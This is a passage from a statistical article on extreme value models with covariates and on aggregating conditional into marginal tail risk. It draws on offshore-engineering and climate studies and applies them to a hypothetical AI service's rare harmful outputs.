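# Aggregate risk measures from extreme value models with covariates

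## Extreme value models with varying parameters

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values of a quantity, such as the highest flood of a year or the tallest wave of a storm. People use it mainly to extrapolate. An offshore engineer may need the wave height that occurs once in 1,000 or 10,000 years but have, as Towe, Ross and colleagues note in *covXtreme* (2023), at most about 100 years of observations. The theory supplies a small family of formulas for the far tail of a distribution, and the engineer estimates their parameters from the observations.

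Extremes also depend on conditions. Storms from some directions raise higher waves than storms from others, and where the sea level is rising, this year's highest tide has a different distribution from the highest tide of fifty years ago. Statisticians call such a recorded condition a covariate. A model with covariates gives a separate probability of an extreme event for each covariate value, such as each season or year.

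A single decision usually has to cover all the conditions. A dike has one height, and a company either releases an AI system or holds it back. Making such a decision requires combining the probabilities for the different conditions into one number, an aggregate risk measure. One can average the probabilities over the conditions, add them up over a period, calculate the chance of at least one event in that period, consider only the worst condition, or weight each event by the loss it causes. A plan can be acceptable under one of these measures and unacceptable under another. Most of the theory comes from hydrology, climate statistics and offshore engineering, where the problem is old, but the same problem arises in deploying AI systems.

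### Annual maxima and threshold exceedances

Suppose a year contains m independent observations from one distribution F. The largest of them lies below z only if all m do, which has probability F(z)^m. For a fixed z this probability runs off to 0 or 1 as m grows, so to get a useful limit one has to shift and stretch the scale along the way. The central theorem of the subject is that if any limit then exists (other than a single point), it belongs to the generalized extreme value (GEV) family:

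G(z) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(z − μ)/s]^(−1/ξ) }, wherever the square bracket is positive.

Here μ is the location, s the positive scale and ξ the shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp{−exp[−(z − μ)/s]}, the Gumbel distribution. Daily flows and temperatures depend on the previous day's values, but *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) explains why, under mild conditions, the maxima of a dependent stationary series have the same limiting family as those of an independent series.

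Annual maxima waste data, since a year with three great floods contributes only one of them. The alternative keeps every value above a high threshold u. Its formula follows from the GEV in two steps. If F(z)^m is close to G(z), then m·P(Y > z) is close to −log G(z), which is the square bracket raised to the power −1/ξ. Dividing the value at u + y by the value at u gives the probability of an excess larger than y among the observations that pass the threshold:

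P(Y > u + y, given Y > u) ≈ [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ), with σ = s + ξ(u − μ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution. It has the same shape ξ as the GEV but its own scale σ, and at ξ = 0 it becomes the exponential tail exp(−y/σ).

Doubling the scale σ doubles the excess that corresponds to each probability. The shape ξ matters much more far from the data. At an excess of 5 scale units, a shape of 0 gives a probability of 0.0067 and a shape of 0.25 gives 0.039, about six times as much. At 15 scale units, the probabilities are 0.0000003 and 0.002, a ratio of about 6,400. Doubling the excess squares the probability when the shape is 0, but when the shape is 0.25, a doubling far out in the tail only divides the probability by about 16, because the tail there behaves like a power law with exponent 4. A negative shape gives a tail that ends at the excess −σ/ξ. An error in ξ that hardly shows among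 the observed exceedances can therefore dominate the estimate at the level of interest.

The generalized Pareto formula applies only to observations above the threshold u. Multiplying it by ζ, the probability that an observation exceeds u, gives the probability that a single observation exceeds z: P(Y > z) = ζ[1 + ξ(z − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

### Parameters that depend on a covariate

To let the tail vary with a covariate x, one replaces the constants by functions of x:

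P(Y > z, given x) = ζ(x)·[1 + ξ(x)(z − u)/σ(x)]^(−1/ξ(x)).

The conditional tail risk is the probability of exceeding a level given one value of the covariate. The functions linking the model's parameters to the covariate can be as simple or as flexible as the data allow. *Fusing Sparse Observations and Dense Simulations for Spatial Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), a study of US coastal sea levels, uses a GEV location that is linear in time, μ(t) = μ0 + μ1(t − 2000), and keeps the scale and shape fixed. Two thirds of the observation sites in the federal network showed a significant upward trend. *Changes over time in the 100-year return value of climate model variables* (2025) lets all three parameters change with the year. *evgam* (Youngman, 2020) describes software in which each parameter is a smooth function of the covariate x, with the scale modeled on the log scale to keep it positive.

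The threshold can be fixed or vary with the covariate. *Exploring climate change effects on concurrent floods and concurrent droughts* (2026) describes a varying threshold u(x), set so that the probability of exceeding it is the same small number α in all conditions. With a fixed threshold, the exceedance probability ζ(x) varies instead. Meurer, Buschow and colleagues point out in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026) that a warming trend changes the number of exceedances. Leaving ζ(x) out when comparing conditions is an easy mistake, and it can overstate the risk in a condition where exceedances are large but rare.

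A cruder scheme divides the covariate into bins. Towe and colleagues, whose software serves offshore engineering, bin storm peaks by wave direction and season and treat all peaks within a bin as draws from one generalized Pareto distribution. They cite a comparison on ocean data in which such step functions did about as well as smooth curves. They let threshold and scale differ between bins but estimate one common shape, because the shape is harder to estimate, and they accept some bias in return for less variance. Meurer and colleagues provide some support for this choice, since they found no reliable sign that the tail shape of European summer heat had changed with the climate. But if one bin does have a heavier tail than the rest, a common shape will hide it, and the error will be largest at the most extreme levels.

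When the covariate is season, combining the distributions into a single risk measure is uncontroversial. *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* (2026), on offshore wind farms along the French coasts, uses a separate distribution for the maximum of each calendar month. The product of the twelve is the distribution of the annual maximum if the monthly maxima are independent, and a check of the model's residuals found no remaining dependence. Every year contains each month once, so nobody has to choose the weights. When the covariate is calendar year or kind of request, the risk measure depends on which years a structure will stand or on what users will ask.

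### Return levels and return periods

Engineers summarized risk with a single number, the return period, long before they used covariates. Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), in *Hundred years of return period*, trace it to Fuller's 1914 work on American floods. It is based on the assumption that annual maxima are independent and identically distributed.

The T-year return level z(T) is the level that the annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T, and T is the return period of that level. Solving the GEV formula for it gives

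z(T) = μ + (s/ξ)·{ [−log(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 },

and the threshold model, with n independent observations a year, gives approximately z(T) = u + (σ/ξ)·[(nζT)^ξ − 1]. Rootzén and Katz (2013), in *Design Life Level*, use a hypothetical dike whose yearly highest water level starts out with location 1, scale 1 and shape 0.1, in metres. If nothing changed after that first year, the 100-year level would be 6.8 metres and the 1,000-year level 11.0. With a shape of 0 they would be 5.6 and 7.9.

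When the distribution of the annual maximum doesn't change from year to year, the return level z(T) has three equivalent interpretations. First, by definition, it is the 1 − 1/T quantile of the annual maximum. Second, it is the level that the annual maximum exceeds in one of every T years on average, since each year contributes 1/T to the expected count. Third, it is the level for which the mean wait until the first exceedance is T years. If p = 1/T, the first exceedance comes in year t, after t − 1 years without one, with probability (1 − p)^(t−1)·p. This is the geometric distribution, which TU Delft's *Return Period* uses to derive the result. Its mean m satisfies m = 1 + (1 − p)m, because one year always passes and, with probability 1 − p, the wait then starts again. Solving for m gives m = 1/p = T.

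The quantile and the expected number of events do not require independence between years, because the quantile concerns a single year and expected counts add up even if wet years come in runs. Dependence matters more for waiting times, where Volpi and colleagues distinguish the time from now to the next event from the time between two successive events. The two have the same distribution when years are independent. They prove that the mean time between events remains 1/p for dependent stationary processes as well. However, dependence changes the distribution around that mean, and therefore the chance of a failure within a given number of years.

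If years are independent, the probability of N years without an exceedance of the T-year level is (1 − 1/T)^N, so the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N. TU Delft's *Return Period & Design Life* uses this to show that a structure that must last 25 years with a 5% chance of failure has to withstand the 488-year event. When N equals T, the probability of at least one exceedance is 65.1% for T = 10 and 63.4% for T = 100. It tends to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as T grows, because T·log(1 − 1/T) tends to −1. The water is expected to pass the 100-year level once per century, but this is an average over centuries with no exceedances (37%), one (37%), two (18%) and more than two (8%). Towe and colleagues give an equivalent definition of the return value for large T, as the level that the maximum of T years stays below with probability 1/e.

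An expected count of one therefore leaves a substantial chance that no event occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. This gives an average of one harmful output a day, as the paper says. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, so more than a third of days have none. A footnote in the paper instead approximates this chance, 1 − (1 − ε)^n, as nε = 1, but that approximation is accurate only when nε is small.

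By the same arithmetic, counting events gives a different return period from counting years with at least one event. A year can have several floods, but the annual-maximum method counts that year only once. If exceedances follow a Poisson process (independent events at a constant rate) with an average interval of A years, the return period T from annual maxima satisfies 1/T = 1 − exp(−1/A), known as Langbein's formula. T is 1.58 years when A = 1 and 10.5 years when A = 10. Dell'Aira, Cancelliere and Meier (2025), in *Generalizations of Langbein's Formula under Non-Stationarity, Mixed Populations, and Over- or Under-Dispersion*, put the gap at about half a year for rare events, which matters much less for a dam than for nuisance flooding.

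All of this assumes that the distribution of extremes is the same every year. Chance's *Quantifying the Risk of Extreme Events Under Climate Change* quotes the statistician Emil Gumbel, who warned in 1941 that the theory requires a climate with no systematic change, both while the data accumulate and over the extrapolation period. When conditions change, the three readings generally give different levels.

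### A three-category example

We can try every measure on the same example, a hypothetical AI service whose requests fall into three categories. Every response receives a severity score, and the scores within each category share one tail, as in the bins of the offshore model. The tail model applies above a threshold of 10. The harm level is 30, meaning that a response scoring 30 or more counts as the harm to be avoided. The deployment period, the stretch of use over which the risk is added up, is 10 million requests.

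| Category | Share of traffic | Requests in the period | Chance per request of passing 10 | Scale | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 9.9% | 990,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.25 |

These figures are invented, chosen only to keep the arithmetic short while letting the measures disagree. The basic version also assumes that the shares are known and fixed, and that requests are independent given their category. The example differs from offshore practice in giving C a different shape from A and B, which a model with a common shape would not allow. B and C have the same scale, so beyond the threshold they differ only in shape.

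The severity score is also an assumption, and a larger one than it may look. Wave height is measured in metres, but harm from a language model has no such unit, and the usual scores are coarse. Angell and colleagues use an automated judge that assigns one of five values between 0 and 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful and the rest as harmless. A generalized Pareto distribution can't be usefully fitted to such scores, because a bad answer and a catastrophic one can both score 1.

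Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) come closer to the form the example needs in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They define a real-valued severity for each response and estimate the probability that it reaches a given level under a stated distribution of prompts. The severities they measure are output length and repetitiveness, which relate to the use of computing resources, and they warn against reading the probabilities as rates in deployment.

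The shape parameter of a harm score depends on how the scorer spaces the scale, a problem that measurements in metres do not have and that finer grading would not remove. Taking logarithms of a score with a power-law tail gives an exponential tail, with shape 0, even though the responses are the same. The shape of 0.25 in category C therefore describes both the responses and the scoring rule, and an extrapolation from observed scores to the harm level also depends on the scorer's choice of spacing.

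## Conditional and marginal tail risk

Let r(z, x) be the conditional tail risk, the probability that an observation exceeds the level z when the covariate has the value x. If w(x) is the proportion of observations with that value, the marginal tail risk is the average

r(z) = Σ w(x)·r(z, x),

with an integral in place of the sum when x is continuous. This is the law of total probability. It assumes nothing about the form of the tails, and it does not require independent observations.

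In the three-category example, the harm level lies 20 above the threshold. A request in category A produces a response at the harm level with probability 0.0001·exp(−20), or 2.1 × 10⁻¹³. For B the probability is 0.001·exp(−10), or 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, and for C it is 0.01·(1 + 0.25·20/2)^(−4), or 6.7 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying these by the traffic shares of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001 and adding the products gives a marginal risk of 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, or about one request in 14 million.

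The weights must refer to the same unit as the probabilities. Offshore engineers work with probabilities per storm, so Mackay and Jonathan (2020), in *Assessment of Return Value Estimates from Stationary and Non-Stationary Extreme Value Models*, weight each season or wave direction by its share of the storms. A season that lasts a quarter of the year but brings half of the storms gets a weight of one half.

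The threshold model needs the same care, because the generalized Pareto formula gives a probability per exceedance. Gyarmati-Szabó, Bogachev and Chen (2016), in *Nonstationary POT modelling of air pollution concentrations*, write the marginal distribution of the excesses as an average over the density of the traffic and weather conditions. Taken literally, this is right only if the chance of exceeding the threshold is the same under every condition. Otherwise the average must use the density of the conditions at the moments of exceedance. In the example, A has 90% of the traffic but 45% of the responses above 10, while C has 0.1% of the traffic and 5% of those responses. Averaging the three excess distributions by traffic share and multiplying by the overall chance of exceeding 10 gives a risk at the harm level of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, which is 32 times too low. Averaging the full probabilities r(z,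 x), which include the threshold probability ζ(x), avoids this error.

### Conditional and marginal return levels

For a small probability p, the conditional return level is the z that solves r(z, x) = p for a given x, and the marginal return level is the z that solves r(z) = p. Gyarmati-Szabó and colleagues define both for pollution measured every 15 minutes beside a road in Leeds. Their conditional level changes from one measurement to the next with the traffic and weather, while the marginal level is a single number for the site.

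Published versions of the marginal equation differ in how they get from single observations to years. Mackay and Jonathan, with M storms expected a year, find the T-year level by setting the marginal risk per storm equal to 1/(TM). Belzile, Hazra and Yadav (2023), in *An utopic adventure in the modelling of conditional univariate and multivariate extremes*, instead require that the annual maximum exceed the level with probability 1/T. With m observations a year, this means solving

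[1 − r(z)]^m = 1 − 1/T.

They average over the covariates and then raise the result to the power m. For covariates tied to the calendar, Youngman instead raises each month's or day's distribution to a power that reflects its length, then multiplies the results. The logarithm of his product is the sum of the terms m·w(x)·log[1 − r(z, x)]. For small risks, log(1 − r) is close to −r, so both methods give approximately exp[−m·r(z)] and lead to the same averaged equation at the levels that matter.

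The equation rarely has a closed-form solution, even when every conditional return level does, so a computer has to search for z. The search only needs to cover the range between the lowest and highest conditional return levels. Above the highest, every conditional risk is smaller than p, so their average is too, and below the lowest, they are all larger than p, as is their average.

When p is one in ten million, the level is 16.9 for category A, 28.4 for B and 144 for C. The marginal level is 28.1.

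### What goes wrong when one averages something else

Averaging the parameters before calculating the risk can greatly underestimate the aggregate risk. Weighted by traffic, the example has an average threshold probability of 0.000199, an average scale of 1.1 and an average shape of 0.00025. A generalized Pareto tail with these parameters gives a risk of 2.6 × 10⁻¹² at the harm level, but the correct figure is about 27,000 times as large.

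Weighting the scale and shape by each category's share of the responses above the threshold improves the estimate considerably, but the risk is still too low by a factor of 57. This weighting is arguably more appropriate because the two parameters describe only those responses. It gives an average scale of 1.55 and an average shape of 0.013, and raises the risk to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹.

An exceedance probability is a strongly curved function of the parameters, so its average can differ greatly from its value at the average parameters. For exponential tails, the probability of an excess above y is exp(−y/σ), which is convex in the scale σ wherever σ is less than y/2. Therefore, once y is more than twice the largest scale present, the average of the probabilities is always greater than the probability at the average scale. For example, if scales of 1 and 3 are equally common, the average scale is 2.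 At an excess of 20, the probability at the average scale is 0.000045, whereas the average probability is 0.00064, nearly all of it from the scale of 3.

Averaging the return levels fails in a similar way. The traffic-weighted average of the three category levels, 16.9, 28.4 and 144, is 18.2, whereas the correct level is 28.1. Responses would exceed 18.2 about 23 times in ten million requests instead of once. Category A contributes 15.2 of the 18.2 because it has 90% of the traffic, yet it produces almost none of the responses near 28.1.

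This error grows as p gets smaller. Far out in the tail only category C matters, so the marginal level is the level that C exceeds with probability p/0.001. With a shape of 0.25, multiplying a probability by 1,000 divides the excess by about 1,000^0.25, or 5.6. The marginal excess therefore approaches 18% of C's excess at probability p, whereas averaging the levels gives C's excess a weight of only 0.1%.

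An average of levels can also be too high. Suppose one request in 100 million belongs to another category whose responses always score 10 billion. That category adds 100 to the average level but barely changes the marginal level exceeded by one response in ten million, because it can account for only a tenth of those exceedances. The average and marginal levels agree when the conditions hardly differ, in which case there is little reason to model the conditions separately.

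### Which category the extremes come from

The marginal risk is a sum, so one can ask how much of it each category supplies. The answer depends on the level.

| Severity level | Marginal risk per request | Share from A | Share from B | Share from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 15 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% | 63% | 37% |
| 30 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ | under 0.001% | 6% | 94% |

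B and C change places at a severity of about 21.9.

This matters for any test made below the harm level, as most tests must be because the harm itself is too rare to observe. If the developers of the service run ten million representative requests, they can expect about 102 responses above 15, of which 81 come from category B and 14 from C. Eliminating every exceedance in B would reduce the count above 15 by 80% but the risk at the harm level by only 6%. Blocking category C would reduce the count by only 14% but the risk of harm by 94%. Developers who treat a severity of 15 as a stand-in for harm would therefore focus on B, although C accounts for most of the risk. Comparing two versions of the system at the lower level could similarly favour the version with more harm.

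Testing at a lower level misleads only to the extent that the tails fall at different speeds. If all categories had tails of the same form and scale, their shares would stay constant above the threshold, and a count at 15 would rank them correctly. The developers therefore need separate information about how fast each tail falls, and the 14 responses from C are little data for estimating this.

The example is exaggerated for clarity, but Mackay and Jonathan constructed a milder one for ocean waves. In one of their simulated climates, the shape parameter varies with the covariate between −0.3 and 0.1, and the curve of marginal return levels changes slope at a return period of about 40 years. They warn that a relatively benign interval of the covariate with a heavy tail may determine the return levels for very long periods, even when the sample contains too few large values from that interval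 to show it. They also think that positive shape parameters in some sectors may be unrealistic for waves. A severity score has no comparable physical background, so a mixture of shapes is harder to rule out.

### Why the largest shape parameter wins

For a positive shape ξ, the tail [1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ) behaves like a constant times y^(−1/ξ) when y is large. If two categories have shapes 0.25 and 0.2, their tails fall like y^(−4) and y^(−5), so the ratio of the first category's contribution to the second's grows in proportion to y. The traffic shares, threshold probabilities and scales are constant factors in this ratio, so the heavier tail still dominates once y is large enough. An exponential tail eventually falls below any power tail, and a tail with negative shape ends at a finite value. If several categories share the largest positive shape, their shares of the far tail approach fixed proportions.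 If all the shapes are zero, the category with the largest scale dominates.

The delay is often shorter than expected. If category C made up one request in 10,000, a tenth of its present traffic, it would overtake B at a severity of about 28.9 instead of 21.9, which is still below the harm level.

The theorem about the largest shape concerns a limit, which may be a good approximation only at levels too extreme to matter. A designer who needs the level for one in ten million may be well short of that range. In the example, category B still accounts for more than a tenth of the exceedances at the marginal return level of 28.1.

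The changing composition also means that the marginal tail is not generalized Pareto, even though every conditional tail is. A generalized Pareto tail is threshold stable, which means that when the threshold rises by v, the excesses still follow a generalized Pareto distribution with the same shape ξ, while the scale changes from σ to σ + ξv (Lescart, Kiriliouk and Naveau, 2026, *A sub-asymptotic model for bivariate threshold exceedances*). For ξ < 1, the mean excess is (σ + ξv)/(1 − ξ), which is linear in v.

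The mean excess of a mixture of different tails does not increase linearly with the level. In the example, responses above 10 exceed that level by 1.6 on average, and the mean excess is 2.3 at 15, 3.5 at 20 and 8.9 at 30. The increase per unit of severity grows from 0.14 to 0.24 to 0.54 between these levels, because the heavy-tailed category makes up a larger share of the exceedances as the level rises. The increase settles at one third, the value for category C alone, only well above 30. Anyone who fitted a single generalized Pareto tail to the responses between 10 and 15 would find a shape near 0.1 and extrapolate from it.

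Mackay and Jonathan point out that raising the threshold further leaves only the conditions that produce the extreme tail, so the remaining distribution is again close to generalized Pareto, but it also leaves few exceedances to fit. In the example, the threshold would have to be about 30, and ten million requests would produce fewer than one exceedance on average. Modeling the conditions and ignoring them are two ways to estimate the same marginal risk, so the choice depends on which gives the better estimate.

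### A heavy tail from light ones

So far the heavy marginal tail came from one heavy category. It can also arise when no condition has a heavy tail at all.

Suppose that each excess Y is exponential with a rate λ, so that P(Y > y, given λ) = exp(−λy). The rate is the inverse of the scale, and a slow rate means a long tail. Let the rate vary from one exceedance to the next according to a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter β, whose density is

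β^α·λ^(α−1)·exp(−βλ)/Γ(α), for λ > 0.

To get the marginal tail, average exp(−λy) over this density. The two exponentials combine into exp[−(β + y)λ], and the integral of λ^(α−1)·exp[−(β + y)λ] over all positive λ is Γ(α)/(β + y)^α. The gamma functions cancel, which leaves

P(Y > y) = [β/(β + y)]^α = (1 + y/β)^(−α).

This is exactly a generalized Pareto tail, with shape ξ = 1/α and scale σ = β/α. Lescart and colleagues state the same result as a ratio. Dividing an exponential variable with rate 1 by an independent gamma variable gives a generalized Pareto distribution, and every generalized Pareto distribution with positive shape arises this way.

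A gamma distribution of rates with α = 4 and β = 8 gives a shape of 0.25 and a scale of 2, the values for category C. C's heavy tail might therefore be a mixture of light, exponential tails with different rates. The average rate is 4/8, or 0.5, which is also the rate of category B, whose scale is 2. B therefore has the tail that C would have if every exceedance in C decayed at C's average rate. Among responses that pass the threshold, the probability of reaching 30 is 0.000045 in B and 0.0067 in C, a 147-fold difference due entirely to the variation in the rate.

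Most of the harmful responses come from exceedances with low rates. Among exceedances of level 10 + y, the rates again follow a gamma distribution, with β + y in place of β. The average rate falls from one half at level 10 to one seventh at the harm level of 30. Only 3% of the exceedances in C have a rate below one seventh, but they account for 57% of the responses that reach 30. This is the same effect as in the table of shares, with a continuum of hidden conditions instead of three categories.

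A true power law requires conditions with rates arbitrarily close to zero. If there is a slowest rate, the marginal tail eventually becomes exponential with about that rate. This matters more at higher levels. Excluding the rates below 0.05 from category C would remove 0.08% of its exceedances and reduce its risk by 5% at 30 and by 92% at 144. Data from below the harm level could hardly settle whether rates arbitrarily close to zero exist, because *Modeling Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* (2026) notes that finite mixtures of exponentials can approximate any completely monotone function as closely as desired. The generalized Pareto tail with positive shape is such a function, so a handful of exponential conditions can imitate a power law over the whole observed range and diverge from it at higher levels.

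*Hierarchical space-time modeling of exceedances with an application to rainfall data* (2017) applies the gamma representation to rainfall. It lets a hidden gamma-distributed rate vary over space and time, and the excesses at each place still have a generalized Pareto distribution. *Spatial hierarchical modeling of threshold exceedances using rate mixtures* (2019) extends the idea to rates that follow other distributions, for which the marginal tail is no longer generalized Pareto. The gamma distribution is convenient, but real conditions may not follow it. The marginal tail can also lengthen without a gamma-distributed rate. When Mackay and Jonathan fixed the shape at −0.1 and let the scale increase up to threefold along the covariate, the marginal tail became clearly longer. Shifting only the location hardly changed the tail's form.

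*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports a close parallel in language-model data. If a model solves a mathematics problem with probability q at each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − q)^k, which falls exponentially in k. For 128 problems and a family of small models, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, but the average over the problems fell like a power of k, because a small fraction of very hard problems remained unsolved after very many attempts.

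Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate after k attempts falls like k^(−b) exactly when the density of q near zero behaves like q^(b−1). The same rule applies with severity in place of the number of attempts, since the gamma density behaves like λ^(α−1) near zero and gives a tail that falls like y^(−α). In a second data set, one model had no group of cases with q near zero, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. These results are about attempts rather than severity, so they are not evidence about the tail of a harm score, but they show that variation between prompts can be large enough to turn exponential behaviour into a power law.

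The integral is the same whether the rate varies or is fixed but unknown to the analyst, though the difference matters when risks are added up over many requests.

### The question each number answers

The conditional tail risk is the chance of a response at the harm level given the request's category. For requests in C, it is one in 15,000. The marginal tail risk is the same chance for a request drawn at random from the traffic, and it is one in 14 million. The marginal risk does not describe any category particularly well, because nine requests in ten have a risk about 345,000 times lower than this and those in C have a risk 940 times higher.

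The choice between conditional and marginal risk depends on what can still be decided once the covariates are known. A filter that can refuse individual requests can use the conditional risk, because each request's category is known before the decision. A dike's height has to serve for every season, so its designer needs a marginal level. Gyarmati-Szabó and colleagues recommend the conditional return level for examining scenarios, such as the effect of a new traffic policy on extreme pollution. A scenario fixes the conditions, so how often they occurred in the past doesn't matter.

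The organisers of a data competition at a 2023 conference on extreme value analysis set tasks on both conditional and marginal levels, using one simulated data set of 70 years. The first task was to estimate the level that a day's value exceeds with probability 0.0001, for each of 100 given sets of covariates. The second was to estimate the 200-year level of the whole series. *Extreme value methods for estimating rare events in Utopia* (2023) defines this as the level that a random day's value exceeds with probability 1/(300·200), since the fictitious years have 300 days. *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024), on the same competition, describes the conditional levels as an important complement to the static return level.

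Accurate estimates of marginal tail risk do not guarantee accurate estimates of conditional tail risk. Belzile and colleagues submitted 50% intervals for the true conditional level in 100 cases, and 36 of them contained it. Their predictions were correct on average, but too high where the true level was low and too low where it was high. Someone who needed only a typical value would not have noticed these errors, but a warning for a particularly dangerous day would have been too weak.

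The return period of a flood is a marginal measure, which averages over the conditions that make some periods worse than others. It is appropriate for a wall that will stand for decades, but it understates the conditional risk in the months after a large flood, when the conditions that caused the flood may persist. Towe, Tawn and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the clustering of extreme events for short-term risk assessment*, mention the English village of Harbertonford, which flooded 21 times in 60 years, including six times between 1998 and 2000. They propose publishing a measure of the short-term risk alongside the return period.

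The two numbers also change differently when use changes. If category C grew from 0.1% to 1% of the traffic and B shrank by the same amount, the marginal risk at the harm level would rise about ninefold, to 6.7 × 10⁻⁷, even though no request had become more dangerous. A marginal risk is defined relative to a population of requests, so it is incomplete without the weights.

Conditional risks are relative too, because they depend on which covariates someone chose to record. Category C's risk of one in 15,000 may be an average over hidden conditions, as in the gamma mixture. If the developers learned to tell the slow rates from the fast ones, they would replace that figure with a range of very different risks, some far higher, but the marginal risk for the same traffic would not change.

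## Estimating the overall tail with and without covariates

Someone who needs only the marginal return level can estimate it in two ways. A pooled model fits one generalized Pareto tail to all the data, without the covariate. A covariate model fits a tail for each condition and then averages the exceedance probabilities.

The marginal tail is a mixture, so it is not generalized Pareto. A pooled model therefore has the wrong form unless the threshold is high, which leaves few data. A covariate model can use a lower threshold in each condition, and so more observations, but it has more parameters to estimate. Its fit also depends partly on moderate storms, which may carry little information about the largest ones. Mackay and Jonathan conclude that one can't choose between the two models from theory alone.

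### The dispute in offshore engineering

Mackay and Jonathan had earlier disagreed on this question, and their joint paper recounts the exchange. In 2008, Jonathan, Ewans and Forristall simulated storms from two directions with different distributions and found that models with covariates gave less biased return levels. Mackay, Challenor and Bahaj objected in 2010 that real wave climates change smoothly with direction and season. They simulated storms whose distribution varied continuously through the year, then fitted a separate model to each of several seasonal bins. A single model fitted to the pooled data had lower bias and variance in every case, and the binned estimates got worse as the number of bins grew.

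The cause was errors in the shape parameter, which do not cancel when the estimated probabilities are averaged. Suppose two categories both have the tail of category C in the running example, with scale 2 and shape 0.25, but the fitted shapes are 0.05 and 0.45. The average fitted shape is correct, but the estimated probabilities of an excess above 20 are 0.0003 and 0.0226. Their average is 0.0115, which is 1.7 times the true value of 0.0067.

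Jonathan and Ewans replied in 2011 that the pooled model had benefited from a lucky choice of threshold, and that in practice nobody would know where to set the threshold. Jones, Randell and colleagues (2016), in *Statistics of extreme ocean environments*, compared a pooled model with three kinds of smooth covariate model on simulated storms. The pooled model gave the best estimate for all directions together in one of their wave climates, although they had expected it to do badly. Most of the storms in that climate, and the largest ones, came from directions around 120°, where the pooled tail fitted well. It fitted very badly around 270°, but storms from there were rare and small.

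Jones and colleagues repeat two explanations from the 2008 paper for such successes. The threshold may be so high that only storms from the most extreme directions remain, or several errors may happen to cancel at the return level of interest. They add that one can't know beforehand whether this will happen.

Errors can cancel in the three-category example too. Ten million requests produce about 1,990 responses above 10, with a mean excess of 1.58. A single generalized Pareto tail with that mean excess and a shape of 0.15 gives a risk of 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ at the harm level, close to the correct 7.1 × 10⁻⁸. At a severity of 144, the same tail gives a risk about 50 times too low. The estimate at the harm level is also sensitive to the shape. A shape of 0.1, only about two standard errors away, would more than halve it.

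### A comparison on simulated storms

Mackay and Jonathan designed their study to test both the 2010 result and the objection about thresholds. Each simulated data set contained 1,440 storm peaks, equivalent to 20 years with a storm every five days. Storms were equally likely at every value of a single covariate, which could stand for direction or season. Their severity followed a GEV distribution whose parameters varied with the covariate like a cosine. Earlier studies had simulated only exceedances of a threshold, so the pooled model could not use low thresholds. The GEV describes every storm, so Mackay and Jonathan could vary the threshold for both models, keeping between 10% and 40% of the storms.

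Mackay and Jonathan's covariate model is binned like that of Towe and colleagues, with one shape common to all bins. It has up to eight equal bins, or twelve in some runs. A penalty limits how much the scale varies between bins. The software sets the penalty's strength by cross-validation, fitting the model to nine tenths of the data, checking how well it predicts the rest, and repeating this for each tenth. The pooled model is the same but with a single bin. Mackay and Jonathan generated 10,000 data sets for each case and compared the estimated 100-year and 1,000-year levels with the true ones.

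They began with a climate in which the covariate had no effect. As in 2010, separate fits in each bin became more biased and more variable as the number of bins grew. With eight bins and the highest threshold, each bin had only 18 exceedances. The large-sample standard error of a shape ξ fitted to n exceedances is (1 + ξ)/√n, which is about 0.21 here. The true shape was −0.1, so a tail with an upper limit could easily look unlimited. Sharing one shape across bins removed most of the problem for up to eight bins, and the penalty on the scale kept the estimates fairly stable beyond that. The 2010 result was therefore evidence against estimating many separate shapes, and much less against using covariates in general.

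The next table gives the results for climates that did vary. Total error is the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance. The mild conditions are those with the lowest location and scale.

| What varied with the covariate | Bias of pooled model | Bias of binned model | Smaller total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location only, 100-year level | Too low, less so with a high threshold | Closer to zero with up to 3 bins | Binned, with 5 to 8 bins |
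| Scale by ±25%, 100-year level | Too low | Lower still with more bins | About equal |
| Scale by ±50%, 100-year level | Slightly too high | Drifts downward with more bins | Binned, by a little |
| All three, mild conditions with a somewhat longer tail, 100-year level | −2% to −4% | +2% to +4% | About equal |
| All three, mild conditions with a much longer tail, 100-year level | Slightly too low | Too high, more so with more bins | Pooled |
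| The same climate, 1,000-year level | Far too low | Less biased, with 4 or more bins | Binned |
| All three, mild conditions with a shorter tail, 100-year level | −2% to −12% | Lower still | About equal |

The differences were modest as long as the shape was constant. In a separate experiment with linear trends in location and scale, keeping only the top 10% of storms removed most of the covariate's effect on the pooled estimate. This weakens the objection that the pooled model works only if the threshold happens to be well chosen, at least for climates like these.

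The binned model also had a tuning problem. With three bins, its estimates jumped upward when the scale varied strongly, because two of the bins covered a wide range of scales. The storms in each of those two bins were themselves a mixture with a longer tail, which raised the shape parameter that all the bins shared. Placing the bin edges at random removed the jump.

### Two opposite failures

Both models fail in the climate whose tail is much longer in mild conditions, but at different return periods. The shape parameter in this climate is −0.3 in the harshest condition and 0.1 in the mildest. The simulation's formulas give a storm in the harshest condition a 4.6% probability of exceeding a level of 4, compared with 0.1% in the mildest. No storm in the harshest condition can exceed 6, but about one in 6,300 does in the mildest. The level of 6 has a return period of about 150 years, between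 the two that Mackay and Jonathan tested.

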